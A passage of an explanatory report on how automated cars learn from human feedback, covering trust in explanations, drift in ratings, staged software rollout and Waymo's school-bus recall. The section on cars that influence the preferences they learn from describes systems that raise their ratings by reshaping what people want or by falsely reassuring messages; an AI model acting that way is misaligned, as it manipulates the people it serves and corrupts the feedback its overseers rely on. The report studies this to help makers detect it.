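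The result for feedback is weaker. In the researchers' model, drivers with inconsistent alerts trusted the car less than those with consistent ones, by about 4.5 points if they had the early zigzag and about 9 if they had the late one. The overall effect was not statistically significant, but with around 30 drivers for each kind of alert, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. Manchon and colleagues call for a larger sample.

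Drivers looked at the road more when the light turned orange, even when nothing was there. So the false alerts changed reliance, but a researcher who had collected only trust scores would have concluded that they made no difference.

#### Why the results differ

| | Kaufman and colleagues | Omeiza and colleagues | Manchon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message | Sentence, written and spoken | Spoken sentence | Lights, sounds and symbols |
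| Faulty messages | Two of every three clips | 1 of 22, or 12 of 24 | Six in 35 minutes |
| Main question | Comfort and confidence after each clip | Safety and anxiety after each ride | Trust in the system during the drive |
| Effect of faulty messages | Lower ratings | Lower ratings when half were wrong | No significant change in trust |

The level of automation probably isn't the reason, because all three cars were meant to drive without supervision, although Manchon and colleagues' participants sat as drivers and eventually had to take over. Because the cars weren't meant to need supervision, the experiments don't show how a wrong explanation affects someone supervising a Level 2 car.

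The results differ partly because the studies measured trust differently. Kaufman and colleagues also asked about general trust in automated vehicles before and after the clips, and it barely changed. People just felt that they understood the vehicles' decisions less well. Wrong explanations may therefore affect judgements of a particular moment more than general trust. But Manchon and colleagues asked their question straight after the alerts, so they should have detected any large drop, even a brief one.

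The kind of message seems the more important difference. Anyone watching can spot a message that misidentifies a pedestrian as a cyclist, but drivers can't check an orange light in the same way because it doesn't identify anything specific. In interviews afterwards, drivers often claimed to have understood false alerts, for instance by assuming they had overlooked a hazard. The frequency of errors may matter too, since one wrong message in 22 did little harm in Omeiza and colleagues' experiment. No experiment here varied the kind of message and the error rate together, so their separate effects remain uncertain.

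These studies also don't settle whether driving or explanations matter more. Manchon and colleagues compared a coloured light with an alarming swerve, and a milder swerve might have had less effect than a worse message. Participants in the study by Kaufman and colleagues rated explanation accuracy as more important to their choices than the car's driving ability, but nothing in the driving had given them a reason to change their minds.

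### Empty and misleading explanations

An empty, or placebo, explanation such as "Stopping because the car needs to stop" sounds like a reason but adds no information. Omeiza and colleagues cite research by Eiband and colleagues in which placebo explanations had positive effects similar to those of real ones. A maker that compares its new message only with silence could therefore credit the content with an effect that any message would have had. Including an empty message in the test would separate the effect of the content from the effect of receiving a message at all. The vague messages that Omeiza and colleagues tested were close to empty, but they still named a cause.

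Tone can have a similar effect. *The Impact of Explanation Design on User Perception in Autonomous Driving Scenarios* (Jin, Fang and colleagues, 2025) reports an online experiment with 270 people in which emotionally worded explanations scored higher than rational ones, or none, on several ratings, including trust. Emotional wording doesn't tell a passenger anything more about whether the car can handle the next junction, so, like message A in the invented results, it could easily raise reliance in both safe and dangerous situations.

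Misleading explanations matter most when people can't detect them. Kaufman and colleagues cite work outside driving by Cabitza and colleagues, in which non-experts tended to miss errors in a system's explanations and believe the system anyway. A passenger told about a cyclist behind the delivery van would be no more likely to notice an error. The maker could test for this by showing people a car that brakes because of a false sensor reading, with a message that attributes the braking to a cyclist, and seeing whether they keep relying on the car. None of the experiments by Kaufman, Omeiza, Manchon and their colleagues tested whether an explanation can hide a fault. The car never drove badly in the first two, and the lights in Manchon and colleagues' experiment gave no reason for the zigzag.

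### Stating uncertainty

A car could instead show that it is uncertain, with a message such as "Slowing because the view is blocked." Experiments have found mixed effects on trust. *Longitudinal effects of visualizing uncertainty of situation detection and prediction* (Jansen, Colley and colleagues, 2025) reviews several of them. Symbols that signalled the system's limits increased trust in one experiment, while bars or percentages reduced it in two others. The displays that reduced trust still worked if they did so only where the car was likely to fail.

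Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues studied overtrust in a simulator by continuously showing people the car's uncertainty and measuring how they monitored it. According to Omeiza and colleagues, the display, an animated heartbeat, helped people calibrate their trust and made them more aware of the situation.

People may still prefer a car that expresses high confidence. In *Uncertainty on Display* (2025), 26 pedestrians in virtual reality encountered an automated car that displayed how confident it was about giving way. They viewed the car more positively when it displayed higher confidence. If passengers respond the same way, a manufacturer that uses their approval to train the car's messages will train them to overstate confidence. The manufacturer should check stated confidence against what actually happens, so that when a car gives a 90% chance that a pedestrian will wait, the pedestrian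 waits about 90% of the time.

#### Repeating the test over days

Almost all of this evidence comes from single sessions, most of them an hour or less. Jansen and colleagues ran a longer study, in which 50 people watched eight-minute videos of city driving every morning and evening for three days. Coloured overlays marked the vehicles, people and signs that software had detected, and icons showed whether it predicted that each pedestrian would cross. The software made real mistakes, which stayed visible in the overlays.

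Average trust rose from 3.43 out of 5 on the first day to 3.78 on the second and 3.92 on the third, and perceived safety rose too. But nobody watched the videos without the overlays, so the rise may have come from three days of uneventful driving. Trust also rose within one session in Kraus et al.'s simulator when nothing went wrong. The researchers added the overlays to footage they had already recorded, so the displayed mistakes could not affect the driving. People came to trust the car more while watching its apparent errors, but we can't tell from this study whether that added trust was justified.

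*Trust Development and Explainability* (2024) has a design closer to what a carmaker needs. It followed 171 people for seven days as they used a learning assistant that recommended material for quizzes. The assistant either worked or malfunctioned, and either gave explanations or didn't. Nobody's safety depended on it, though. In a car, people might become less alarmed by wrong messages after a week, or they might start ignoring even the accurate ones.

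## Detecting drift in the feedback

A four-star rating may mean something different in December than it did in January. Research on automated driving has no settled definition of this problem, and neighbouring fields study parts of it under names such as preference drift, expert drift and reputation inflation. Here, feedback drift includes changes in who gives the feedback as well as in what it means. A maker that overlooks it may retrain the driving policy to fix a fault that doesn't exist, or claim an improvement that didn't happen.

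### Five causes

| Cause | Example | Telltale sign |
|---|---|---|
| Raters' standards move | Riders get used to smooth stops and start giving a slightly rough one three stars instead of four | The same people score the same old recordings lower but still rank them in the same order |
| Preferences change | A driver who liked taking bends briskly has a baby and now wants to take them gently | The same person reverses a choice between two recorded paths |
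| Different people answer | Enthusiasts rate the first driverless taxi rides, and commuters rate the later ones | Each person's ratings hold steady while the average moves |
| The improved car meets different problem cases | Once the car can handle roundabouts, drivers start using the system in town, where driving is harder | Ratings hold steady within each kind of situation while the mix of situations changes |
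| The car or its explanations change what people approve of | Confident messages lead passengers to accept late braking | Approval changes among people with the new version but not among similar people who kept the old one |

Standards can rise or fall. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) proposes tracking how voters on Arena, a site where people vote on chatbots' answers, judge chatbots that have not changed. If only the pool of voters had changed, each voter's verdicts would stay the same. If people adapt to better AI, the same voter should become harsher over time, and people who join later should be harsher from their first vote. A taxi operator would find these causes harder to separate, because new riders who have already used good driverless cars may bring a higher standard with them, so the mix of riders and their standards would change together.

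*Reputation in the Long-Run* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2017) attributes at least 35% to 45% of a rise in one online marketplace's feedback scores to raters applying lower standards. Raters were candid while their feedback was private, but scores began to inflate once it became public. *Reputation Inflation* (2022), by the same economists, reports rising average ratings in five marketplaces. Their explanation is that giving bad feedback has a downside for the rater. That downside may be smaller in a driverless taxi, which has no driver to offend.

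Where people choose to use the system affects which situations their feedback covers. In *Exploring the usage of supervised driving automation in naturalistic conditions*, Tesla and BMW drivers used Level 2 automation for 63% and 57% of their time on highways, but less than 8% on roads with limits below 70 km/h. An update that changes this pattern can raise the overall intervention rate even when the car drives better. Suppose drivers intervene 20 times per 1,000 km on motorways and 200 times per 1,000 km in town, and 5% of their automated distance is in town. Overall, they intervene 29 times per 1,000 km. An update then cuts both rates by a fifth, and drivers like it enough to raise the town share to 20%. The overall rate rises to about 45 per 1,000 km, even though the rates on motorways and in town both fell.

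The causes can also trigger one another. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) warns that when a system changes how common a problem is, people can start to classify borderline cases differently. For example, if the car improves and a reviewer who used to see ten hard stops an hour now sees one, the reviewer's standards might shift so that firm stops count as hard.

### Taking a rise in ratings apart

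Suppose the mean ride rating of a driverless taxi service rises from 3.8 to 4.2 out of 5 in a year when the operator releases several updates. The operator wants to know how much of the 0.4-point increase could be due to better driving.

At the start of the year, a group of riders rated an anchor set, a fixed collection of recorded situations. The same riders now rate it again, without knowing how old the recordings are or which software was driving. Their average rises by 0.25 even though the recorded driving is identical, so the riders have become more lenient. The operator then weights this year's ride ratings so that each type of rider, such as tourists or daily commuters, counts as much as it did last year. This removes another 0.10 from this year's average ride rating.

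| | Points |
|---|---|
| Rise in the mean rating | 0.40 |
| Minus the rise on identical recordings | 0.25 |
| Minus the effect of a different mix of riders | 0.10 |
| Left as possible improvement | 0.05 |

This subtraction assumes that riders became more lenient by the same amount on real trips as on recordings, and that the two corrections don't overlap. If this year's riders, rather than last year's, had rated the anchor set, the 0.25 could already include the effect of the new mix. The operator would then have subtracted 0.10 twice, and the correct remainder would be 0.15.

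The remaining 0.05 may be an improvement, but easier routes, lower fares or more persuasive messages could also have produced it. It could also be chance, because the errors in the three figures accumulate. If those errors are independent and each figure has a standard error of 0.03, the standard error of the remainder is also about 0.05.

The anchor set needs recordings of mediocre and bad driving as well as excellent driving. A recording that scored 4.9 the first time has almost no room to score higher, so a set of only excellent driving would hide growing leniency among raters.

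### When interventions fall

*User-Driven Adaptation* (2024) treats a gradual fall in complaints as a more reliable sign that a car is adapting to what people want than their stated preferences are. This has some support, since three of its 20 participants gave answers about routes that didn't clearly match their stated preferences. But people may also complain less because they have given up, and drivers may intervene less because they have stopped watching.

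According to CleanTechnica's *IIHS* (2020), drivers in the first four-week IIHS trial were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month with Pilot Assist as at the start. In the later trial by Reagan and colleagues, one of the three groups was often distracted or hands-free with Pilot Assist from the start, so a carmaker can't assume that drivers new to the system start out attentive.

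To tell better driving from weaker supervision, the maker can ask independent reviewers to watch recordings of the same stretches of road from before and after an update and mark each moment when the driver should have stepped in. In this invented example, drivers intervene half as often after the update, whether the driving has improved or supervision has weakened.

| Per 1,000 km | Before | After, if the car drives better | After, if drivers watch less |
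|---|---|---|---|
| Interventions | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Moments that needed one | 16 | 7 | 16 |
| Needed moments when the driver intervened | 14 (88%) | 6 (86%) | 7 (44%) |
| Needless interventions | 6 | 4 | 3 |

If the car has improved, reviewers find fewer moments that needed a driver, and drivers still catch most of them. If drivers have become less watchful, reviewers find as many such moments as before, but drivers miss more than half of them. Both changes can happen together, so the maker should report both rows instead of looking for a single explanation.

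The reviewers shouldn't know the software version or whether the driver intervened, so each clip has to stop before any intervention, and the reviewers have to judge what was about to happen. They also need to see stretches in which the driver did nothing, because a log of interventions omits the times when a driver should have intervened but didn't.

Reviewers tend to miss more faults as the car improves and faults become rarer. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people missed an average of 51.1% of problem cases when these made up 10% of what they saw. They missed fewer when problems were more common, but raised more false alarms. Adding reviewers doesn't necessarily help, because if each one misses more than half of the problems, a majority vote will usually miss them too. An improved car could therefore look even better than it is. A reviewer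 who starts calling firm stops hard has the opposite effect, and a maker can't know in advance which effect will be stronger. It can find out by mixing in clips with known faults and counting how many the reviewers catch.

An easier check is to look at where interventions have become less frequent. In the simulator study by Schwager and colleagues, one driver repeatedly corrected the car after speed limit increases at 500 metres and 3,000 metres, and the learned speed changed there on each drive. If interventions fall mainly at places like these, that suggests the car is driving better. If they also fall where the software drives exactly as before, the drivers' behaviour has changed.

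### Remedies and their costs

The simplest way to detect drift is to ask the same question again. The maker should repeat some questions on the same day as well as months later, because people contradict themselves even within a session, as Liu and colleagues found with lane changes. Suppose people repeat their choice 85% of the time on the same day and 75% of the time after six months. Only the difference of 10 percentage points is evidence of drift. This check adds a few questions for each person, and some people will remember their first answer and repeat it to be consistent.

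Anchor sets need regular work from the same raters, some of whom will leave. The recordings also age as roads and vehicles change, and a video can't reproduce how a stop felt. The maker could replace a few recordings at a time and have people rate both old and new ones for a while. It should also record each rater's time on task, breaks, workload and what they saw beforehand, which would help to show whether a lower score came from a new standard or a long shift. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that preference datasets for language models often have timestamps, but training usually treats disagreement between raters as noise around a fixed preference.

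Labels go out of date, so older ones can be given less weight. With a half-life of six months, a year-old label counts a quarter as much as a new one. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes research in which this kind of exponential discounting kept the total loss from drifting preferences within a limit, while standard direct preference optimisation got worse. But discounting reduces the effective amount of data. Three years of steadily collected labels would have the same total weight as about eight and a half months of fresh ones. Discounting by age also assumes that all labels go out of date at the same rate. Last winter's ratings of driving on snow may be the best the maker has, and a label that marks a path as unsafe shouldn't count for less just because it is old.

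Automatic change detection raises an alarm when a signal, such as the average anchor rating, moves further than chance would explain. It needs few resources to run, but investigating its alarms can take a lot of work. A maker that checks 20 independent signals every week, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, will get an average of one false alarm a week. Even a real alarm doesn't identify which of the five causes produced the change.

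The best way to tell how the car itself affects ratings is to keep a randomly chosen group on the old version. If both groups' ratings rise equally, the update probably isn't the reason. But the maker then has to support two versions, and people in the comparison group may hear about the new one and become dissatisfied with theirs. The method is better suited to changes in comfort and explanations, because the maker can't justify withholding an urgent safety fix for the sake of a comparison.

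### Methods for drifting preferences and drifting experts

Many learning systems, including the emotion-based controller by Mo and colleagues, assume that preferences stay fixed. Three research groups published methods in 2026 that drop this assumption, but none tested its method on driving.

*PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) is based on the observation that preferences rarely change all at once. A driver who begins to want gentler braking may still want the same following distance, and discounting all old feedback would make the system relearn both. *PEARL* instead increases its uncertainty only about the features involved in a surprising mistake, and tries alternatives for those features.

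To decide what is surprising, it keeps a running average of its errors for each person:

new average = 0.3 × old average + 0.7 × latest error

Suppose the system's predictions of a driver's ratings are usually off by 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, and its prediction for one braking style is then off by 0.6. Because this error is so much larger than usual, the system becomes less certain about that style. The running average of its errors also jumps to 0.45, so it tries other styles with this driver more often. As its predictions improve, it goes back to choosing the style it predicts the driver will rate highest.

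Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy tested this on 1,500 people's ratings of answers from 21 chatbots. To imitate drift, they inverted the ratings of half the people, turning likes into dislikes and vice versa.

| Method | Average rating after the change (0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| PEARL | 0.641 |
| Best rival that also tried uncertain options | 0.616 |
| Keeps learning but always picks its best guess | 0.601 |
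| Best method that used only a window of recent feedback | 0.560 |
| Random choice | 0.542 |
| Stops learning before the change | 0.541 |

When the researchers inverted three-quarters of the people's ratings, the system that had stopped learning scored 0.480, clearly worse than random choice. Without any drift, PEARL scored 0.681 and the system that always picked its best guess scored 0.684, so watching for change barely lowered the score.

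People's tastes seldom reverse suddenly, but PEARL also did better than always picking the best guess when tastes changed more gradually. A bigger difficulty for a carmaker is that PEARL learns by trying options with uncertain predictions, and on a public road those options would all have to be safe and lawful. PEARL also has no way to identify why its predictions went wrong, since its errors would jump whether the driver's taste changed or someone else borrowed the car.

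Bui and Huynh (2026), in *BECON*, deal with stated preferences that may be out of date, such as a comfort setting that an owner chose last year. Their system also infers the current preference from recent experience and blends the two. In simplified form:

preference used = (1 − *α*) × stated preference + *α* × inferred preference

The more certain the system is of its inference, the larger *α* becomes. The paper also analyses how much history to use. A long history averages out noise but contains more outdated behaviour. Under the paper's assumptions, the best length is proportional to the drift rate to the power −2/3, so if preferences drift eight times as fast, the best history is a quarter as long. A maker could apply the same reasoning to the half-life of its labels, once it had measured how fast its customers' preferences drift.

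In tests with drifting preferences, BECON had the best average score on all eight tasks, seven with simulated robots and one with a building's energy use. Its lead ranged from 4.45 against 3.37 for a humanoid robot to 7.08 against 7.03 for the building. The simulated worlds stayed the same, whereas a car's software changes at the same time as its driver's preferences. BECON also lets the acceptable level of cost or risk change with the preferences. That may suit an energy budget, but a carmaker shouldn't loosen a safety limit because a driver has become more tolerant of risk.

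Experts' performance also drifts, often within a day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, was 82.74% in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning. The paper also identifies nine people in an image-labelling dataset who passed its attention checks but were over 10 percentage points less accurate in the second half of their sessions than in the first.

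Their method decides whether software or a human expert should handle each case, accounting for how the expert's accuracy changes over time. On an image-labelling task with simulated experts modelled on three real annotators, it raised the combined accuracy of human and software from 90.4% to 93.7%, from 91.5% to 93.7% and from 93.9% to 94.8%. When the researchers replayed the annotators' real answers, the gains were 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points, though the smallest could be due to chance. The method also improved results with simulated experts on chest X-rays and hate speech.

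Most of the gain came from learning the expert's usual pattern. Withholding all information about the expert's recent answers lowered performance by at most 0.36 percentage points on the image task, although that information mattered more when the expert departed from the pattern. Mou and colleagues point out that a system that rarely hands cases to the expert can't detect when the expert recovers. Similarly, a carmaker that stops asking a driver about braking once it has learned their preference won't find out when that preference changes. It has to keep asking occasionally, even when it expects to know the answer.

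### Cars that influence the preferences they learn from

All of these methods treat drift in people's feedback as independent of the system, but a car can also cause it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, show that a system trained to satisfy people can score higher by making them easier to satisfy. In their main example, a recommender system shows conspiracy theories to a user named Bob. He dislikes them at first, but they turn him into a conspiracy theorist who wants to see more.

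The same arithmetic applies to a taxi. Suppose a passenger always rates gentle driving 3 and rates their first brisk ride 1. That first ride gets them used to brisk driving, so they rate every later brisk ride 5. Over *n* rides, gentle driving earns 3*n* points and brisk driving earns 1 + 5(*n* − 1).

| Rides | Gentle driving | Brisk driving |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 9 | 11 |
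| 10 | 30 | 46 |

A system that maximises the total over three or more rides will drive briskly from the start, against the passenger's initial wishes. Training reinforces whatever earns more points, so this can happen without any intention to manipulate the passenger.

Judging every ride by the passenger's original taste would remove this incentive, since brisk driving would score 1 each time. But if the operator first measures that taste after the passenger has become used to brisk driving, the system will keep driving briskly even if the passenger later wants something gentler. Carroll and colleagues call this "lock-in". Retraining may not undo it, because if the system has maintained the passenger's taste, the passenger will express the same taste when asked again.

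Optimizing only the next ride's rating would also prevent the system from accepting a bad first rating to get better ones later. But a falsely reassuring message could raise the rating of the same ride, and the system would ignore any later loss of trust. Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives and found that each one either encouraged undesirable influence or was too cautious. One of them allows influence only if every version of the person, before and after, would be at least as well off, by their own judgement, as if the system did nothing. In some of the examples, the system could meet that standard only by doing nothing.

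But some influence is legitimate learning. A nervous passenger may come to like brisk driving because several uneventful rides have shown them that the car can handle it. Carroll and colleagues accept this and note that changing people is the main purpose of an educational assistant. They also show that the same numbers can describe a welcome change or an unwelcome one, so the mathematics alone can't tell them apart. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), which concerns robots, treats influence as acceptable when it serves the person's own goals, is transparent and leaves room for informed refusal.

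For cars, another test is trust calibration, or how well passengers' trust matches the car's actual safety. Passengers who come to accept brisk driving that is as safe as gentle driving have learned something true about the car, but those who come to accept late braking that leaves less room for a cyclist now overtrust it. This test works only where approval depends on a belief about safety, so it can't show whether a passenger who has simply come to enjoy taking bends faster is better off.

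A maker could also limit how much its system changes people's preferences. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes comparing people's preferences under a system with what they would have been under a baseline, and capping both the total shift and its speed. The group on the old software could serve as the baseline. If 40% of that group and 55% of the people with new messages prefer late braking after six months, the messages have probably raised the share who prefer it by about 15 percentage points. The maker would have to choose the caps before seeing the results and explain why that much influence is acceptable.

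A car that can talk with its driver has more ways to influence the feedback it receives. Feng (2026), in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, describes a car that asks its driver to pause a film and look at approaching roadworks. The driver glances up and says "I'm ready." The glance might show understanding or only compliance, but either way the car prompted it. A carmaker that logged it as spontaneous attention would overestimate how closely the driver watches the road. Feng recommends recording what the system did before each response, including when it stayed silent. Feng also warns that a successful conversation after a driving failure could restore acceptance before the driving improves.

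No road study appears to have measured feedback drift directly, or how much a car changes the preferences it learns from. The closest studies follow drivers' behaviour for weeks or months. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2025) studied how 14 drivers new to partial automation behaved around Tesla Autopilot's attention reminders over a month. Since attention declined during the field trials of driver assistance, drivers' feedback may well change too. To measure that, researchers would need the same people to judge the same recorded driving before and after at least one software update, alongside a group that kept the old version.

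## Releasing an update and watching its effects

After retraining the driving policy or rewriting the car's messages, a maker has to install the new version in cars that people already use and have expectations about. Real traffic will contain situations that no test included, so the maker should release the update in a way that exposes faults early and makes them quick to undo.

### From replay to the whole fleet

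Engineers first rerun recorded drives with the new software, including rare situations such as a cyclist hidden by a van. Besides an average score, they need a list of every situation that the old version handled and the new one does not. The recordings should also cover situations that seem unrelated to the change. The new version then has to stay within the fixed safety and legal limits.

Before releasing a version that passes, the maker should write down which results would make it stop the release. It then sends the version to a small, randomly chosen group of cars, perhaps 1% of the fleet, while similar cars keep the old version for comparison. The maker compares safety events, interventions and ratings within each kind of situation, and repeats the trust measurements from its baseline. If the results are acceptable, it extends the release to perhaps 10% of cars and then to all of them.

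The maker can undo a release by reinstalling the old version, or it can keep the new version but stop using it in the situations it handles badly, which narrows the operational design domain. Narrowing the domain is better if the old version has serious faults. Either way, people who had begun to adapt to the new driving have to adapt again, so the maker should tell them about the change.

### How a better car can fit its driver worse

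Suppose a driver-assistance system can handle 80 of the 100 situations on a driver's usual routes. After a year, the driver knows which 80 and takes over in the other 20. An update then fixes 15 of those 20 but breaks 5 of the 80. The system now handles 90 situations, but the driver's habits still fit the old version, so the driver may rely on it in the 5 it can no longer handle.

| Situations out of 100 | Before the update | Just after it |
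|---|---|---|
| The car can handle | 80 | 90 |
| Driver relies on the car, and it copes | 80 | 75 |
| Driver relies on the car, and it fails | 0 | 5 |
| Driver takes over needlessly | 0 | 15 |
| Driver takes over where the car would fail | 20 | 5 |

The driver's choices matched the car's ability in all 100 situations before the update and in only 80 after it. The car also now fails in five situations where the driver doesn't expect it to. Until the driver learns which situations these are, the driver and car together may be less safe than before the update, even though the car is better.

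A useful message tells drivers specifically what changed, for example that the car now gives way at small roundabouts but may brake late where two slip roads merge. A general message such as "Improved driving in towns" would not help much, because it raises trust in the five situations the update made worse as well as the 15 it fixed. The maker should also have the car repeat the warning as it approaches such a merge, since few drivers will remember a list they read once. Better still, the maker could hold the update back until it has fixed those five situations.

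### Waymo's "confidently assertive" cars

For years, Waymo's driverless taxis had a reputation for hesitating. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) describes how that changed in San Francisco. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, said the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive", which was necessary to expand in such a busy city. He also said that cars that are too passive disrupt traffic. For example, if a stopped delivery truck blocks the lane, the cars now cross a double yellow line to pass it, as a human would. Ludwick did not attribute the change to riders' ratings, so the case is evidence about releasing a new driving style more than about learning from feedback.

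Riders and pedestrians noticed the change. Jennifer Jeffries, who had spent nearly 3,000 minutes in Waymo's cars, used to avoid them for trips downtown, and had once sat for several minutes behind a double-parked car. She now takes them there, although some of their manoeuvres have struck her as "really close". Marc Schreiber was on a crosswalk when a Waymo car surprised him by starting to accelerate as soon as he had passed its front. He guessed that the company had made the cars more aggressive. Like many pedestrians, he had learned what to expect from the old version, and a message to riders would not have reached him.

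### The school-bus recall

A more serious problem was reported the same autumn. Drivers in the United States must stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus, then drove around the front of it and past the stop arm, near children who were getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, opened an investigation on 17 October after seeing a media report, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo said the car had approached from an angle where the lights and stop sign were not visible, as reported in ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?*

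Waymo gave a more general cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it submitted on 10 December. Its cars had long been programmed to move out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. As a result, a car that had stopped for a school bus could wrongly classify itself as blocking the bus and drive on to clear the way. Waymo deployed this release broadly in mid-September and dates the first known case to 22 September.

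An old feature became dangerous because a different part of the software changed. Engineers who replayed only the situations they expected the new predictions to affect might have left out stopped school buses. Even if they had included them, a replay that ended when the car stopped would have counted as a success.

A small first release would probably not have revealed the fault either. Waymo knew of 12 police citations related to the fault between 25 September and 14 November, when its cars were driving about two million miles a week. That is roughly one citation per 1.2 million miles. A trial with 1% of the fleet's mileage would have taken over a year, on average, to produce one. Violations were more common than citations, but even if they were ten times as common, the first would have taken about six weeks, on average, to occur.

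Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October. On 30 October, the company decided on a fix outside its normal release schedule, and it installed the fix in stages between 5 and 17 November. On 5 November, the first day of the rollout, it wrote to reassure the Austin school district (Austin ISD) about the update. In a letter of 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), Austin ISD counted 19 illegal passes since the school year began, five of them after that reassurance. Some of the cars involved in those five may not have had the fix yet. If so, the district was wrong to conclude that the update had failed, but Waymo could have prevented the misunderstanding by giving the date by which every car would have the fix.

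The district asked Waymo to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee compliance, but Waymo refused. "The Waymos were not learning," Pickford, an assistant chief of the district's police, told The Texas Tribune (2026). Pickford added that human drivers tend not to reoffend after getting a ticket. But one driving policy controls all the Waymo cars, so a ticket doesn't change how they drive unless Waymo changes the software. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the fix when Waymo filed the report.

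### A remote worker's answer

Illegal passes continued in January 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate, published preliminary findings about one of them in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus with its lights flashing and both stop arms out. The car sent Waymo's remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five human-driven vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

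A remote agent's wrong answer therefore played a part in this incident. The NTSB has not determined the probable cause, and it has not said in its preliminary findings why the agent answered wrongly or whether an agent was involved in the other passes. The failure also differed from the one in the recall, because the car waited until the agent told it that the bus's signals were off. Retraining the driving policy would not correct the agent's mistake. Waymo could give agents a clearer view, ask a second agent when camera images appear to show flashing lights, or have the car wait until the bus has folded its stop arms.

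More incidents followed. The Verge's *Why Waymo is having a hard time stopping for school buses* (2026) describes a Waymo vehicle passing a school bus on 19 January while children were waiting to cross, and counts at least 24 such incidents in Austin. Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* reports that the NTSB is also investigating a pass on 25 March. School Transportation News reports that the Austin district put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024. Austin may therefore be overrepresented, since similar passes elsewhere could have gone unrecorded.

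### Whether the assertive tuning was to blame

No source shows that making the cars more assertive caused them to pass school buses. The two changes became noticeable at about the same time, and driving off to avoid blocking a bus resembles driving assertively to avoid holding up traffic. But Waymo attributes the fault to its prediction software and does not mention assertiveness in the recall report.

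Critics have offered other theories. The Verge reports that several experts found the incidents concerning given Waymo's aim of more assertive driving. Their concern is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that this aim caused the incidents. One of the experts, Missy Cummings of George Mason University, suspects that Waymo has been moving from separate software modules towards a single model that learns the whole driving task. Koopman speculates along the same lines in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*. Waymo has said that it uses a mix of the two approaches.

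Koopman, who has worked on automated vehicle safety for about 30 years, also disputes the cause given in the recall, because in many of the videos the car never visibly stopped or even slowed. This objection is stronger because a fault that makes a stopped car start again can't explain why a car never stopped. The car's failure to recognise some buses, or wrong answers from remote staff, could have contributed. To settle this, Waymo would have to rerun the recorded encounters, switching the assertive tuning and the new predictions on and off separately.

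### Waymo's reply and its safety figures

Waymo said in December 2025 that its update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). In September 2026, Waymo also reported that across 270 million driverless miles, its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers, 95% fewer with serious injuries or worse, and 93% fewer that injured pedestrians.

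These large reductions are a good reason to ride in a Waymo car instead of driving. But we can learn little from them about how the cars behave around school buses, because an illegal pass that hits nobody isn't a crash. Koopman adds that the company drove most of its miles on earlier software, so the total is weaker evidence about the current version. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance.

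Koopman's comparison has a problem too. He divides 24 violations by about 200 Waymo cars in Austin to get 12%, compared with roughly 1% of human drivers. But a taxi in service all day meets many more school buses than a private car does. A fair comparison would use illegal passes per encounter with a stopped bus, but neither side has published that rate.

Koopman argues more convincingly that, while Waymo looked for a fix, it should have treated stopped school buses as outside the operational design domain and kept its cars away from them, for instance by using the district's published stops and times. Cummings called a pause of about an hour and a half a day "not a heavy lift", but the district's November letter had asked for just over eight hours a day. A full pause would therefore have disrupted service considerably, while avoiding particular streets at particular times would have disrupted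 it much less.

According to a June 2026 recall report (NHTSA, 2026), Waymo did restrict freeway driving in another case, after its cars had trouble with construction zones. It began updating the software on 16 June and started to resume freeway trips on 25 June.

NHTSA is now examining whether the school-bus fix worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the agency opened a query into 2,895 vehicles in November 2026 because most of the incidents it had identified came after the fix. The fix clearly did not end the problem, but that majority doesn't show that the rate of incidents stayed the same, because the fault had been widespread for only two months before the fix and NHTSA had many more months afterwards to find incidents. Waymo replied that it has received no citations since March, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA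 Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

Waymo filed two further recalls on 19 November, for cars that entered closed freeway lanes or did not respond properly to police directing traffic. The recalls cover all 4,488 of its vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Waymo had finished one remedy and was still working on the other when *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) was published.

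### What the rules require

American federal law does not require a carmaker to get approval before changing how a car drives. But once the maker finds a safety defect, Part 573 of the federal vehicle-safety regulations gives it five working days to report the defect and requires it to describe the remedy. The maker has to file a recall even if the whole remedy is a software update. In the Austin case, Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it had developed a fix and, if so, whether it would file a recall.

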